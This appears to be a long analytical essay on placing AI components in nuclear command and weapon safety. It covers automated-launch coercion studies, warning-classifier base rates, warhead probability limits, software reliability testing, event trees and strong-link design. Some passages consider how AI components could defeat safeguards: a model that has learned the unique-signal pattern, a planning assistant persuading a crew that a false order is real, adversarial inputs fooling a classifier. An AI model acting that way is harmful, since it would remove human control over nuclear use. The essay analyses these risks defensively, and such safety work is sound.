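One argument for automation is that losing negative control is an advantage. A nuclear threat against another nuclear power is hard to believe, since carrying it out would invite destruction in return. The economist Thomas Schelling's answer was brinkmanship, in which a leader deliberately raises the risk that events will get out of control. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) extend this to machines in *Out of the Loop*. The prospect of retaliation does not affect a computer's decision unless someone programs it to, so a leader who hands the launch decision to a computer gives up some of the ability to back down. This gives the opponent more reason to take the threat seriously.

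Three survey experiments tested the idea, one on British members of Parliament and two on samples of the British public. Participants read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia and a Russian warning to NATO countries not to help. Some read a vague warning, others an explicit nuclear threat, with or without automated launch. Participants found explicit threats of either kind more credible than vague ones and were more willing to give in to them. The paper describes the evidence that automation added to these effects as "somewhat inconsistent", though each study produced some.

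Automated threats also had drawbacks for the country making them. Compared with the vague warning, they made members of the public see Russia as more threatening, favor higher military spending and support nuclear disarmament less. The public also thought accidental use was more likely with automation than without it, but the members of Parliament did not.

In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) state the result more firmly, writing that automation made the threats more credible and participants more willing to back down. The earlier wording is safer to rely on. In both works they call automated launch incredibly dangerous, and in the 2025 paper they write that their results are no reason for states to adopt it. They worry that a state such as Russia might be tempted to do so.

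The political scientists Sechser and Fuhrmann, skeptics of nuclear coercion whose 2017 book the paper discusses, found little evidence that nuclear weapons are useful for more than self-defense, because offensive threats are so hard to believe. Their work predates the experiments and does not settle whether automation would make such threats believable. Verification is a more direct difficulty. Participants in an experiment are told that launch is automated, but a real government would have to find out. Lin's doubts about verifying software apply here too, because an opponent could not rule out a bluff or a hidden off switch.

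The closest precedent is the Soviet system known as Dead Hand or Perimeter. Once switched on, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had lost contact with the leadership, it passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker. It was meant to guarantee retaliation, and two American writers, Lowther and McGiffin, have argued that the United States needs its own version. Unlike with the bombers, silence from the leadership brought the weapons closer to use once the sensors had registered an explosion. A component that launched with no person involved would also violate the American rule on human intent, so its deterrent value could not count in its favor in a surety review.

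### One threshold for two errors

The warning classifier shows the trade in numbers. Suppose that it examines 365,000 harmless events a year, or 1,000 a day, and wrongly labels 1 in 100,000 of them as missiles. Suppose also that the chance of a real attack in any year is 1 in 1,000 and that the classifier would detect 99 percent of attacks. The expected number of false alarms is 365,000 × 0.00001 = 3.65 a year. The expected number of true alarms, counting an attack as one event, is 0.001 × 0.99 = 0.00099 a year. The share of alarms that are real is therefore

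0.00099 / (0.00099 + 3.65) ≈ 0.00027, or about 1 in 3,700.

Although the classifier is extremely accurate, nearly all its alarms are false because harmless events are far more common than attacks. Overall accuracy is useless for judging it, since a program that labeled everything "not missile" would be wrong only about once in 365 million events but would miss every attack.

Like most classifiers, this one produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it raises an alarm. The table adds two other thresholds, with invented but plausible detection rates.

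| Threshold | False alarm rate | False alarms a year | Attacks detected | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 in 10,000 | 36.5 | 99.9% | about 1 in 36,500 |
| Middle | 1 in 100,000 | 3.65 | 99% | about 1 in 3,700 |
| High | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.365 | 90% | about 1 in 400 |

Raising the threshold from middle to high removes about 3.3 false alarms and adds 0.00009 missed attacks a year. The change is worthwhile if missing an attack is less than about 36,500 times as bad as a false alarm. Whoever sets the threshold is making that judgment, even if they are a developer trying only to get a good test score. The right ratio depends on nuclear posture, since a country whose forces can survive an attack loses less from a missed warning. Political and military leaders should therefore decide the setting on the record.

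The chance that an alarm is real also changes with events. If the chance of attack during one week of a severe crisis were 1 in 100, the middle setting would produce about 0.07 false alarms that week and 0.0099 true ones, so about 1 alarm in 8 would be real. The classifier would still give the same label as in a quiet week. False alarms might also become more common in a crisis, when exercises and unusual flights multiply, which would lower the share of alarms that are real.

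Adding a separate source of warning can help much more than changing the threshold. Suppose that officers act only if a second system confirms the alarm, and that it confirms 99 percent of the attacks the classifier detects but only 1 in 1,000 of its false alarms. False alarms then fall to 0.00365 a year, detection falls only to about 98 percent, and about 1 alarm in 5 is real. This works only if the two systems do not make the same mistakes. In Burr's account of the training-tape alarm, which dates it to 1980 instead of 1979, National Security Adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski was about to call President Carter when he was told that other warning systems showed no attack. If those systems had also received the tape, their agreement would not have been evidence of an attack.

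Warhead engineers have more freedom because they can use separate devices for the two halves of the problem. A strong link opens only to a signal pattern that designers chose because nothing in nature resembles it. They can make that pattern less like a lightning strike without making it harder for an authorized crew to send. A weak link withstands normal conditions but fails in a fire, when the weapon no longer has to work. Every added part can break and prevent a proper detonation, but engineers can improve each device largely without weakening the other. The designers of a warning classifier cannot choose the signal it has to recognize, because an enemy's missiles determine what an attack looks like. As long as some harmless events look similar, any threshold will miss some attacks or mistake some harmless events for attacks.

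## Setting a probability limit and showing that it is met

Choosing a threshold for the warning classifier determines the balance between its two types of error, but not how rare either must be. For more than half a century, the United States has had numerical limits on the probability that a warhead will detonate prematurely.

### The limits for warheads

Donnell (2011), in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, sets out the Department of Energy's requirements for the weapons it delivers to the armed forces:

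- In normal environments, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation may be at most one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime. This limit applies until the weapon has received both its enabling signals and its arming signal.
- In abnormal environments, the chance may be at most one in a million for each credible accident or exposure. This limit applies until the weapon has received its enabling signals.

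The enabling signals are the inputs that unlock the weapon for use, including the pattern that opens a strong link. The accident limit is a thousand times looser because it applies only after an accident, and most weapons are never in one.

A third limit, one-point safety, concerns the conventional explosive inside the warhead. In a proper detonation, this explosive compresses the nuclear material evenly, but a bullet or a fire would probably set it off at a single point. If it detonates at any single point, the probability of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million.

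All three limits go back to letters that Carl Walske wrote in March and April 1968. Walske chaired the committee that linked the Pentagon with the Atomic Energy Commission, which then built the warheads. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) describes the problem he was trying to solve. A typical requirement of the time limited the probability of premature detonation through random component failure to one in a million, but had no unit, so nobody could tell whether it applied to each weapon, each year or the whole stockpile. If it applied to each weapon, a stockpile of about 10,000 would carry a risk of 10,000 × 0.000001, or 1 in 100, which was politically unacceptable. Sandia's engineers had meant one in a million per accident.

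Walske kept that figure for accidents and added one in a billion for everyday conditions. The same multiplication gave a risk of 1 in 100,000 for the whole stockpile, which Stevens calls probably acceptable. The one-in-a-billion limit therefore came from working backward from a tolerable national total, not from anything engineers had measured. Walske's letter also predicted that the new standards would not add to development times or costs, which is hard to reconcile with any plan to prove by testing that weapons met them.

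The 1968 wording of the one-point limit applied to any point at which the explosion starts, which ruled out a calculation open to designers at Los Alamos. They had put the chance of a nuclear yield at about 1 in 1,000 if the explosive went off at one particular point. The chance that an accidental detonation would start at exactly that point was perhaps also 1 in 1,000, so they could multiply the two figures to get one in a million. Stevens, who ran Sandia's nuclear safety department, thought the episode exposed a basic weakness in such calculations, because they tend to multiply estimates without carrying forward the error in each.

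According to a Department of Defense safety manual (1996), the department writes the probability limits into each weapon's military characteristics, the document that lists what the armed forces require of the weapon. The Department of Energy then designs the weapon to meet those requirements. The limits supplement the four surety standards, which contain no numbers.

### What the limits leave out

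Walske's limits covered only detonations caused by malfunctioning components, in a weapon that had received no signals except specified ones, such as those for monitoring. The wording Donnell quotes does not mention the cause of the detonation, but it also stops applying once the enabling signals arrive. If a President ordered a launch because of a false warning, the crew would send the correct signals and the weapon would work as designed, so the detonation would not violate the limits. The same would be true if an intruder with the right codes launched the weapon.

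The limits also vary with the stage of use. For missile warheads, Walske accepted a 1 in 10,000 chance of premature detonation between launch and the final arming signal, as a minimum standard that a particular weapon might need to improve on. The limits apply only to nuclear detonations, so they would not have covered the bomber crashes near Palomares, Spain, in 1966 and Thule, Greenland, in 1968, in which conventional explosive in some of the bombs went off and scattered plutonium.

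These limits would apply to a learned component inside a warhead. The maintenance model could affect compliance indirectly by leading technicians to leave a failing safety device in place. The limits do not apply to the warning classifier or the planning assistant, so anyone who wants a probability limit for those has to set a new one.

### How much testing a limit requires

Suppose that a component fails with probability *p* on each trial and that the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After *n* clean trials, testers can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any value of *p* that would have made such a clean run less than 5 percent likely. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives, for small *p*,

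*p* ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The number of clean trials needed is therefore three divided by the limit.

| Limit to demonstrate | Clean trials needed | Time at one trial a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 5 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 50 minutes |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 35 days |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 95 years |

If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and showing one in a million then takes about 4.7 million trials.

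The same rule limits what anyone can learn from operating history. Donnell counts 32 US nuclear weapon accidents, none of which produced even a partial nuclear detonation. Treated as 32 trials, they show only that the chance of a detonation was below about 9 percent per accident. The weapons may have been far safer, but the accident record alone is not enough to show it.

In 1993 two pairs of researchers argued that software could not be shown to meet the strictest limits. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA found that direct testing would take impractically long. Reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the falling rate at which testers find faults, did not remove the need for this testing. They also considered systems in which several separately written programs do the same job, so that a fault in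 one need not make the whole system fail. The calculated reliability of such a system is very high if the programs fail independently, but Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers cannot simply assume this.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) say that their paper, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, was prompted by requirements for failure probabilities below one in a billion per hour or per cycle, the same figure that Walske had chosen for warheads. They looked at a wider range of evidence, including models that calculate a system's reliability from its parts and the argument that its developers followed good practice. Combining several kinds of evidence supported stronger claims than testing alone, but not strong enough to show that a system met such requirements.

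Cheap computing has since weakened part of this case. A thousand copies of a small classifier, each running one trial a second, would complete three billion trials in about 35 days. It is harder to find three billion realistic inputs and to know the right answer for each.

Testing can work well for less extreme limits. Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. In such cases, engineers who only follow a development standard may miss chances to reduce risk. This is compatible with the 1993 papers, because showing that a limit of 1 in 1,000 is met takes only 3,000 trials without a failure.

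There is another route to a very low failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, point out that reviews and other assurance work do not measure failures. They give confidence that the software has few faults or none, from which engineers infer that it will seldom fail. If *q* is the probability that a program has no faults, and *p* is its chance of failing on each use if it does have some, then

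P(no failure in *n* uses) = *q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *q* = 0.99, the program has at least a 99 percent chance of never failing, however often anyone uses it. This is a strong result, given that it needs no billion-trial test. But it falls far short of a one-in-a-billion limit on the chance of failure, because a 1 percent doubt about faults remains.

### What changes with a learned component

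Developers cannot use that second route for a learned component. A program is free of faults if it always does what its specification requires, but the warning classifier has no complete specification, and its developers expect it to misclassify some tracks. In the formula, *q* is therefore close to zero, and the result depends almost entirely on *p*, which developers can estimate only by running trials.

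Those trials have to resemble real use. Developers could run the classifier alongside the existing warning system for a while, without showing its labels to anyone. At 1,000 harmless events a day, 300 days without a false alarm would show a false alarm rate below 1 in 100,000. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000,000 would take about eight years. These results would be good evidence about ordinary days, but a crisis or a new type of rocket may produce tracks unlike anything in the sample. They also wouldn't show how often the classifier misses attacks, because the sample would contain no attacks.

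The trials must also be independent. Tracks that one radar records in the same weather are likely to confuse a classifier in the same way. If developers made three million test tracks by slightly altering 3,000 recordings, in the worst case the tests would count as only 3,000 trials, enough to support a limit of 1 in 1,000. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) develops conservative methods for tests that may be correlated. If developers retrain the classifier, they must start counting trials again from zero, unless they can show that its behavior has not changed in any way that matters.

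An adversary creates a more basic difficulty. The failure rate depends on the inputs as well as the component, and testers estimate it by drawing inputs at random. If one input in a billion fools the classifier, random testing would probably never find it, and under ordinary conditions it would hardly matter. But an enemy who found it could use it every time. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, such inputs could distort early-warning analysis.

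Nuclear engineers had the same difficulty with deliberate human acts. Around 1969 Stevens asked a small group at Sandia what probability of a plutonium release the public might accept. The group had particular trouble with deliberate unauthorized acts, and the work stopped. In Donnell's account, the general requirements against deliberate unauthorized use are qualitative, unlike those for accidents. A reviewer should likewise treat an AI system's measured failure rate as evidence about accidents and ask for a separate argument about attacks.

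### A limit for accidental launch

*Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) proposes a limit for the command system, which the warhead limits do not cover. It calls for nuclear-armed states to agree that AI in nuclear command and control must not increase the risk of nuclear use, and then adopt a measurable objective, such as keeping the risk of an accidental launch below 1 in 10,000,000 per year.

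For a stockpile of 10,000 weapons, Walske's limit for normal environments allows a total risk of 1 in 100,000 over the weapons' lifetime. If that lifetime is 25 years, the risk is 1 in 2.5 million per year, about four times what Saltini and Pan would allow for accidental launch.

Their model is the regulation of civil nuclear power. American regulators at first mostly told operators which safety features to install. A government study in 1975 estimated the probabilities of reactor accidents, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission used the study's methods more widely after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. By 1986 the commission had a benchmark that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation. The commission explains the approach with the example of a parachute, which has to open above 5,000 feet, whether by a rip cord or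 an automatic device.

On this view, requiring a human in the loop is like requiring a parachute to have a rip cord. A state could meet this requirement and still run a high risk of accidental war. Saltini and Pan add that states will use AI in different ways and the technology will keep changing, so an agreed outcome should last longer than an agreed list of safeguards.

By the 3/*n* rule, showing by observation that such a limit is met would take 30 million years without an accidental launch. Analysts therefore have to rely on probabilistic risk assessment, a family of methods that break an accident into steps, estimate the probability of each and combine the results. A fault tree starts from the accident and works backward to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts from an initiating event, such as a false alarm, and works forward through the safeguards that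 could stop it.

### A worked event tree

Saltini and Pan describe an event tree that begins when an AI system invents threat data, but they give no probabilities. With invented ones, the calculation is short. Suppose that an AI system that summarizes warning data produces one false threat report a year, and that three guards stand between the report and a launch:

1. An automatic comparison with other sensors fails to catch the error 1 time in 1,000.
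2. Officers who check the source data fail to catch it 1 time in 100.
3. The President and senior advisers fail to question the resulting recommendation 1 time in 100.

If the guards fail independently, the risk of an accidental launch from this cause is

1 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 10,000,000 per year,

which just reaches the limit. The method also seems to solve the testing problem. Showing that the first guard is this reliable takes 3,000 clean trials, and 300 each are enough for the other two.

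Now suppose that in 10 percent of the cases where the first guard fails, whatever defeated it also defeats the other two. Corrupted data might reach the other sensors' displays, the officers' screens and the President's briefing alike. The risk becomes

1/1,000 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/100 × 1/100) ≈ 1 in 10,000 per year,

a thousand times higher than before. Almost all of it comes from the shared cause, so making the officers ten times more careful in the other cases would barely change the result.

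Testing each guard separately would not reveal the shared cause, which is so rare that it would raise the officers' overall failure rate only from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 99. To show directly that the three guards fail together no more than once in 10 million false reports, testers would have to put 30 million false reports through the whole chain, including the President. The calculated risk is so low because it assumes that the guards fail independently, and nobody can test that assumption to the required level. Butler and Finelli made the same objection to separately written programs, and redundant checks in nuclear security have also failed together.

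### Whether the number means anything

An event tree also counts only the accidents that someone thought of. An analyst in 1978 would have had to imagine a training tape in an operational warning computer. Even with a complete description of a system, there may be too many ways it could fail to consider them all. Stevens's department once analyzed the circuit of a hypothetical electric stove, as an unclassified stand-in for the switching in an early nuclear weapon. Preliminary runs on Sandia's fastest scientific computer suggested that the circuit had more potential failure paths than anyone could practically consider.

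People are even harder to represent. Saltini and Pan concede that probabilistic risk assessment deals poorly with human and organizational factors and with safety culture. In the example, the officers' failure rate of 1 in 100 might be accurate in the first year. After several years of mostly correct reports, the officers might check less carefully and miss 1 in 5 false reports. Even if the guards were independent, the risk would then be 1 in 500,000, which is 20 times higher, without any change to the software.

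Stevens objected mainly to false precision. Pentagon contractors produced fault trees with final probabilities of one in ten billion or less, which no failure records could support. Stevens called such values "unsupportable" and agreed with a colleague at Sandia's Livermore site not to assign probabilities in their safety analyses. Sandia still used fault trees to show how failures could combine. In 1994 Stevens also opposed a draft report that favored replacing part of Sandia's approach with risk assessment methods from the civil nuclear industry.

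Stevens had led the department that developed the threatened approach and so was hardly neutral, but the concern about inputs is well founded. For the Apollo missions, which carried a plutonium power source, NASA assumed that about 1 flight in 1,000 would be aborted. Gene Blake, a Sandia engineer, thought 1 in 10 was more realistic, a hundredfold difference in a single input. The power sources were protected for reentry, and when Apollo 13 had to abandon its landing, it brought one back into the atmosphere without spreading plutonium around the world.

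Some critics doubt that the limit is achievable. Saltini and Pan reply that the attempt would be worthwhile even if states found that they could not quantify the risk with confidence, or that the lowest risk they could reasonably achieve was still too high. Either finding, they argue, would show that a promise of human control is not enough.

That is a good answer when the calculation shows that a system exceeds the limit, but not when the system meets the limit only because somebody assumed that the guards were independent. If a proposed system exceeds the limit even on generous assumptions, a reviewer can reject it on that basis alone. If it meets the limit, the reviewer should find the assumption that contributes most to the result and ask what evidence supports it. In the worked example, no evidence does. Saltini and Pan would not rely on the number alone and would also keep the civil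 regulators' principle of defense in depth, which calls for layers of safeguards that are very unlikely to fail at the same time.

The limit would also be as hard to verify as the pledges of human control that Saltini and Pan criticize. An American official could not check a Chinese estimate without details of China's warning system that Beijing would never release. The limit is more useful as a test that a government applies to its own systems.

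A government needs better inputs for that than the invented ones above. The Federation of American Scientists proposal would supply some of them, though it sets no numerical limit. It calls on Strategic Command, the National Nuclear Security Administration and several Pentagon offices to write a common framework for assessing AI in NC3 and in maintaining the stockpile. Evaluators would measure how often a model's output contains made-up information, using data relevant to its job, some of which may be highly sensitive. They would stage attacks on the model and its operators together, and test operators under realistic conditions, including when they are tired, distracted or under pressure.

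The last of these tests matters most for the event tree, because an officer's failure rate measured on a quiet afternoon could greatly underestimate the rate on a night shift in a crisis. Evaluators could also use these exercises to test for shared failures by sending one false report to the sensors' displays and the officers at once and recording how often both guards fail. A few hundred such exercises would be too few to show that joint failures are as rare as the limit requires, but they could easily reveal that joint failures are too common.

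## Designing so that safety does not depend on the AI component

Warhead designers faced the problem of shared failures long before anyone proposed AI for nuclear command. They too had estimated risk by multiplying the small failure probabilities of separate safeguards, until an accident in 1961 defeated most of a bomb's safeguards at once. Over the next decade or so, they stopped trying to predict how every part would behave in a crash or fire and redesigned the weapon so that only a few parts had to behave predictably. A reviewer might similarly accept some AI components without having to trust them, if something much simpler can block any harm the AI might cause.

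### Goldsboro and the burned circuit boards

On January 24, 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs of about four megatons each. One came close to exploding, according to Sandia accident reports published by the National Security Archive (2022). The breakup pulled the safing pins from that bomb, as a deliberate release would have. Its parachute opened, a battery started, and the bomb went through its normal arming sequence until it reached the arm/safe switch, which was still on "safe".

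The other bomb fell without a parachute, so its high-voltage battery never started. It had the same kind of arm/safe switch that saved the first bomb, but the impact turned the switch to "armed" and also damaged the contacts it needed to work, according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014).

In a memo quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2013), Parker Jones of Sandia later wrote that three of the first bomb's four safety devices had failed and only a simple low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. In one sense the three devices had worked, because they responded to a fall from an aircraft as they would have in an attack, so more devices of the same kind would have added little protection. The remaining switch was also of an unreliable type. Donnell counts 25 such switches that operated inadvertently between 1961 and 1981, through malfunction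 or human error.

In December 1964 a B-58 bomber slid off an icy taxiway at Bunker Hill air base in Indiana and caught fire, and parts of its five nuclear weapons burned. Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, points out that the bombs went from extreme cold to intense heat, a combination their designers had not anticipated. Donnell concludes that designers should expect fire, crushing, shock and stray electricity in the same accident, possibly in the worst order.

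The safety analyses of the time could not account for this. *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998) explains that engineers relied on accident damage to make the weapon safe. They assumed that soldered joints would melt in a fire and break the circuit, and that a short circuit to ground would disable the weapon. They built large fault trees and computer models on these assumptions, usually for one hazard at a time. But nobody had established that the parts behaved that way, and some short circuits could spread damage and make the weapon less predictable.

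Tests at Sandia between 1969 and 1972 showed that the assumptions were wrong. The plastics that insulated wires and circuit boards charred when they got hot enough, and the char conducted electricity. Stevens reports that within a certain range of temperatures and times, engineers had to expect short circuits in every combination of board and plastic they tested. They therefore could not use a circuit diagram to predict where current would flow in a fire. One of the boards came from a warhead that had just gone into production. Sandia had production halted and the first few units recalled, and added fuses to the design.

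By mid-1969, well before these tests ended, Stevens's group had begun asking whether a weapon would behave as its designers had predicted, instead of how it would behave in a fire. The group changed the question because its analysis of the electric stove circuit suggested that tracing every possible failure was impractical. The new question can be answered if the prediction concerns only a few parts whose behavior follows from well-understood physics.

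### Isolation, incompatibility and inoperability

The resulting design rests on three principles, and each corresponds to something physical in the warhead.

Isolation keeps energy that could set off the weapon away from the parts needed for a detonation. Designers enclose those parts in an exclusion region, a volume surrounded by a barrier. Plummer and Greenwood observe that a perfect barrier would make the weapon perfectly safe but also useless, because some energy has to enter before the weapon can fire. The barrier therefore needs a gate, which is a rugged switch called a strong link.

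Incompatibility means that the gate opens only in response to a signal that an accident will not produce by chance. Older safety switches ran on the 28-volt direct current found throughout an aircraft, and a fire could easily put 28 volts across a switch's terminals. A strong link instead requires a unique signal, a fixed pattern often of 24 events.

Any barrier will fail in a hot enough fire, so the principle of inoperability requires the weapon to break permanently before its barrier does. Designers choose a part that the weapon cannot detonate without and make it fail early. This weak link is commonly the capacitor that stores the energy for firing the detonators, and it is built from materials with a low melting point.

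Inside a strong link, two motors or solenoids drive a mechanism that works like a combination lock, with the correct pattern cut into steel teeth. If the input matches that pattern, the mechanism moves the part that lets energy through, such as a set of electrical contacts. If any event in the input is wrong, the mechanism locks, and no further input can advance or reset it.

Designers normally put two strong links of different types in series, so that one cause is less likely to defeat both. The W76-1, a warhead for submarine missiles, has one electrical and one magnetic strong link, according to Sandia Lab News' *Stronglinks*. The two links also respond to different patterns, which in Donnell's diagram of a modern warhead represent human intent and the weapon's trajectory. A crash like Goldsboro might imitate the trajectory of an attack, but it should not reproduce the signal a crew sends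 on purpose.

### How the unique signal works

*The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons* (Spray and Cooper, 1993) gives the most detailed public explanation of the signal. It compares the signal to a maze with a simple choice at each step and no way back, so a single wrong turn ends the attempt. Each event in the signal is one of two types, A or B, and only the order matters.

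If a damaged circuit produced A and B at random with equal probability, its chance of producing a given 24-event pattern would be

(1/2)²⁴ ≈ 1 in 17 million.

Spray and Cooper warn against stopping there, because accidents are not random in this sense. The layout of a circuit board or the order of wires in a cable can make one type of event far more common than the other. Suppose that a pattern has 23 A's and one B, and that a fault produces A 23 times out of 24. The chance of a match is then

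(23/24)²³ × (1/24) ≈ 1 in 64.

A pattern with 12 of each type avoids this weakness, because any bias toward A or B makes a match less likely than it would be with equal probabilities. But equal numbers are not enough, since a live wire swinging between two others could produce A, B, A, B indefinitely and match an alternating pattern. Designers therefore also balance the pairs, so that each event is followed by A about as often as by B. Spray and Cooper do not treat the calculated figure as an absolute measure, because a more complicated regularity could still raise the odds of a match.

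The main practical benefit is that the wiring, converters and computers between the crew and the strong link do not have to fail safely. Spray and Cooper say this holds only if nothing in that path stores the pattern and each event is sent separately. If a computer held all 24 events in memory, a single fault could send the whole correct sequence. Another Sandia report, *Dependence effects in unique signal transmission*, adds that the chance of an accidental match depends on the other traffic in the channel, so a calculation that ignores that traffic can be misleading.

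The pattern is usually unclassified because it protects against accidents, and publishing it does not make an accident more likely to reproduce it. Permissive action links, which protect against unauthorized people, depend on secret codes.

### A fuel fire, step by step

Wolfgang follows an imaginary warhead through an accident. In storage, an ordinary internal safety switch and two strong links protect it. Each has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of opening when it should not. If they fail independently, the chance that all three do so is at most 1 in a billion, which is the limit for normal environments.

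Now suppose that a truck carrying the warhead crashes and brings down a power line.

1. **Electricity reaches the warhead.** Designers assume that the crash has destroyed or bypassed the ordinary switch. The two strong links stay shut because a power line does not supply the right patterns. Together they give 1 in a million, the limit for an accident.
2. **Fuel from the truck ignites.** The warhead heats up. The strong links still hold, and the capacitor still works.
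3. **The capacitor fails.** In an example that Donnell gives, this happens at 300°F (about 150°C). The weapon can no longer fire its detonators, and cooling will not restore it.
4. **The strong links fail.** In the same example they last until 1,100°F (about 590°C). Current may now enter the exclusion region, but there is no working capacitor for it to charge.

The weak link must always fail before the strong link, however fast the fire burns and whichever side it comes from. Wolfgang calls this a "thermal race" and compares it to heating an ice cream bar and a steel padlock. In the first generation of strong links, the weak link might not have failed first. Plummer and Greenwood note that the capacitor serving as the weak link was not always close to the strong link, so a local hot spot could have damaged the strong link first. Designers now try to place the two together.

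The race protects only against a detonation through the firing system. The fire could still set off the conventional explosive directly, which would scatter plutonium. Preventing a nuclear yield would then depend on one-point safety.

### Safety without foreseeing the accident

Sandia calls the result assured safety. Donnell defines it as isolating the parts needed for detonation from any energy that could operate them until after the weapon has become irreversibly inoperable. The definition does not mention fires or crashes, so designers can argue that a weapon meets it without listing every possible accident. Several supporting rules make that argument possible:

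- A weapon needs at least three independent safety subsystems, usually two for abnormal environments and one for normal ones.
- Safety features should be passive, fail safe and be open to verification.
- As few features as possible should be critical to safety, though the set must be complete.
- The case for safety must not rest on a precise description of the accident.

*Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process* (Brewer, 2018) gives a physical barrier as an example of a "passive" feature, because it is already in its safe state and requires no action. An airbag is an active feature because something has to trigger it.

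The same rules explain why strong links have stayed mechanical. Engineers can predict what a steel mechanism will do when it is crushed or heated, but after the charring tests they could not predict what a circuit board would do. Electronic switches would be smaller and easier to make than mechanical ones such as the W76-1's electrical strong link, which has about 250 pieces assembled by hand.

Proving a very low probability remains difficult with this approach. Brewer calculates that one subsystem must pass about 700 tests without a failure to give even 50 percent confidence that it meets its 1 in 1,000 target, and that result holds for only one set of conditions. Sandia therefore says that its designers "assert" that a weapon meets the limits, based on physics, limited testing, quality control and expert judgment. Independent assessors with separate funding and managers then challenge the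 assertion. Warhead designers also have to assume that the subsystems fail independently. They have better reason to do so than in the event tree for false warnings, because they give each subsystem different materials, mechanisms and causes of failure, but Plummer and Greenwood concede that lack of space sometimes prevents full independence.

Almost all of the 32 acknowledged US accidents happened before the first strong links entered service in the 1970s, so they provide little evidence about the newer design. Adoption was slow, and in 1998 the oldest weapons in the stockpile still had no strong links of this kind.

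Operators can also disable the safety features of a good design. One version of the B61 bomb, the first weapon with the new safety hardware, was meant for aging F-4 aircraft that could not send the unique signal in flight. Stevens wanted the loading crew to send it on the ground, as late as possible. The Air Force instead used a bypass switch on the bomb's case, so aircraft stood on peacetime alert with one of the two detonation safety features disabled.

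### Applying the principles to a learned component

Isolation is the nuclear safety principle that carries over best to AI, because it does not depend on understanding the isolated component. Suppose the Air Force let the maintenance model switch a missile's test equipment on and off. A mechanical interlock could cut the equipment's power whenever a warhead was attached. No command from the model, whether caused by error or sabotage, could then send current into the warhead, so the reviewer would have to verify the interlock but not the model.

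However, the interlock has to cover every route. In early designs with strong links, the detonator cables ran from the protected firing unit to the explosive through an unprotected area, and analysts thought of several accidents that could put energy directly on them. Lawrence Livermore responded by adding another strong link at the detonator. In software, the equivalent of an exposed cable might be a maintenance laptop, a remote update service or a shared power controller.

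Incompatibility is much weaker against AI. The figure of 1 in 17 million applies to a fault that produces the pattern by chance. A model that has the pattern in its training data might reproduce it whenever something prompts it to, and locking after one wrong try wouldn't stop the model if its first try was right. Because patterns are usually fixed and unclassified, they could appear in manuals or test logs. The maintenance model is an obvious risk, since its developers would want to train it on records of strong-link tests.

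Brewer's list of ways to keep failures independent includes "no pre-storage of human intent information", and for AI this has to cover more than a device's memory. A reviewer should check the training data, any documents the model can search and any messages it can record as they pass. If the model could have the unique signal's pattern from any of these sources, the signal doesn't dependably protect against it, and the model must have no connection to the channel that carries it. The planning assistant could also convince a crew that a false order is real, and the crew would then send the correct signal themselves.

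Inoperability has no known counterpart inside a neural network. A capacitor stops working at a temperature set by its material, but a network that receives corrupted data generally keeps producing answers, and no measurable level of corruption makes it stop before those answers become dangerous. Developers can add a detector for unusual inputs, but such detectors are usually statistical too and can miss the dangerous ones. Hardware weak links could shut down the computer in a fire but would not protect against bad data.

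Even a reliable shutdown would suit only some uses. Nobody needs a weapon to keep working in a fire, and if the maintenance model shut down, technicians could go back to their fixed schedule. The warning classifier, however, may have to work while sensors are failing and an enemy is jamming radars, because an attack might begin that way. Shutting it down would prevent its false alarms but could also remove a warning of a real attack.

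Brewer gives five tests of whether a safety feature is predictable. The table applies them to a weak-link capacitor and to the warning classifier.

| Test | Capacitor | Warning classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Can engineers point to the critical parameters? | Yes, chiefly the melting point of its material | No, the behavior depends on many parameters together |
| Can they analyze it with available methods? | Yes, with heat-flow calculations | Partly, for small networks and narrow ranges of input |
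| Can they demonstrate it by physical testing? | Yes, by heating samples | Only with test launches, simulations and ordinary tracks |
| Can they produce it repeatably? | Yes, with control of materials and manufacturing | Yes for exact copies, but retraining gives a different model |
| Can they show that critical parameters meet requirements? | Yes, by inspecting and sampling production | No, since nobody can say what value each parameter should have |

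The classifier does well only on repeatability, where software has an advantage because every copy is identical. A component with these results can be useful, but it cannot serve as one of the safety subsystems. Two such classifiers trained on similar data would not count as two unlike strong links either.

### Runtime assurance

An interlock suits equipment that can stay switched off most of the time. For a controller that must act continuously, aviation engineers use a related arrangement called runtime assurance. A complex controller flies the aircraft while a simple monitor checks where the controller's commands will lead. If those commands would endanger the aircraft, the monitor switches control to a simple backup.

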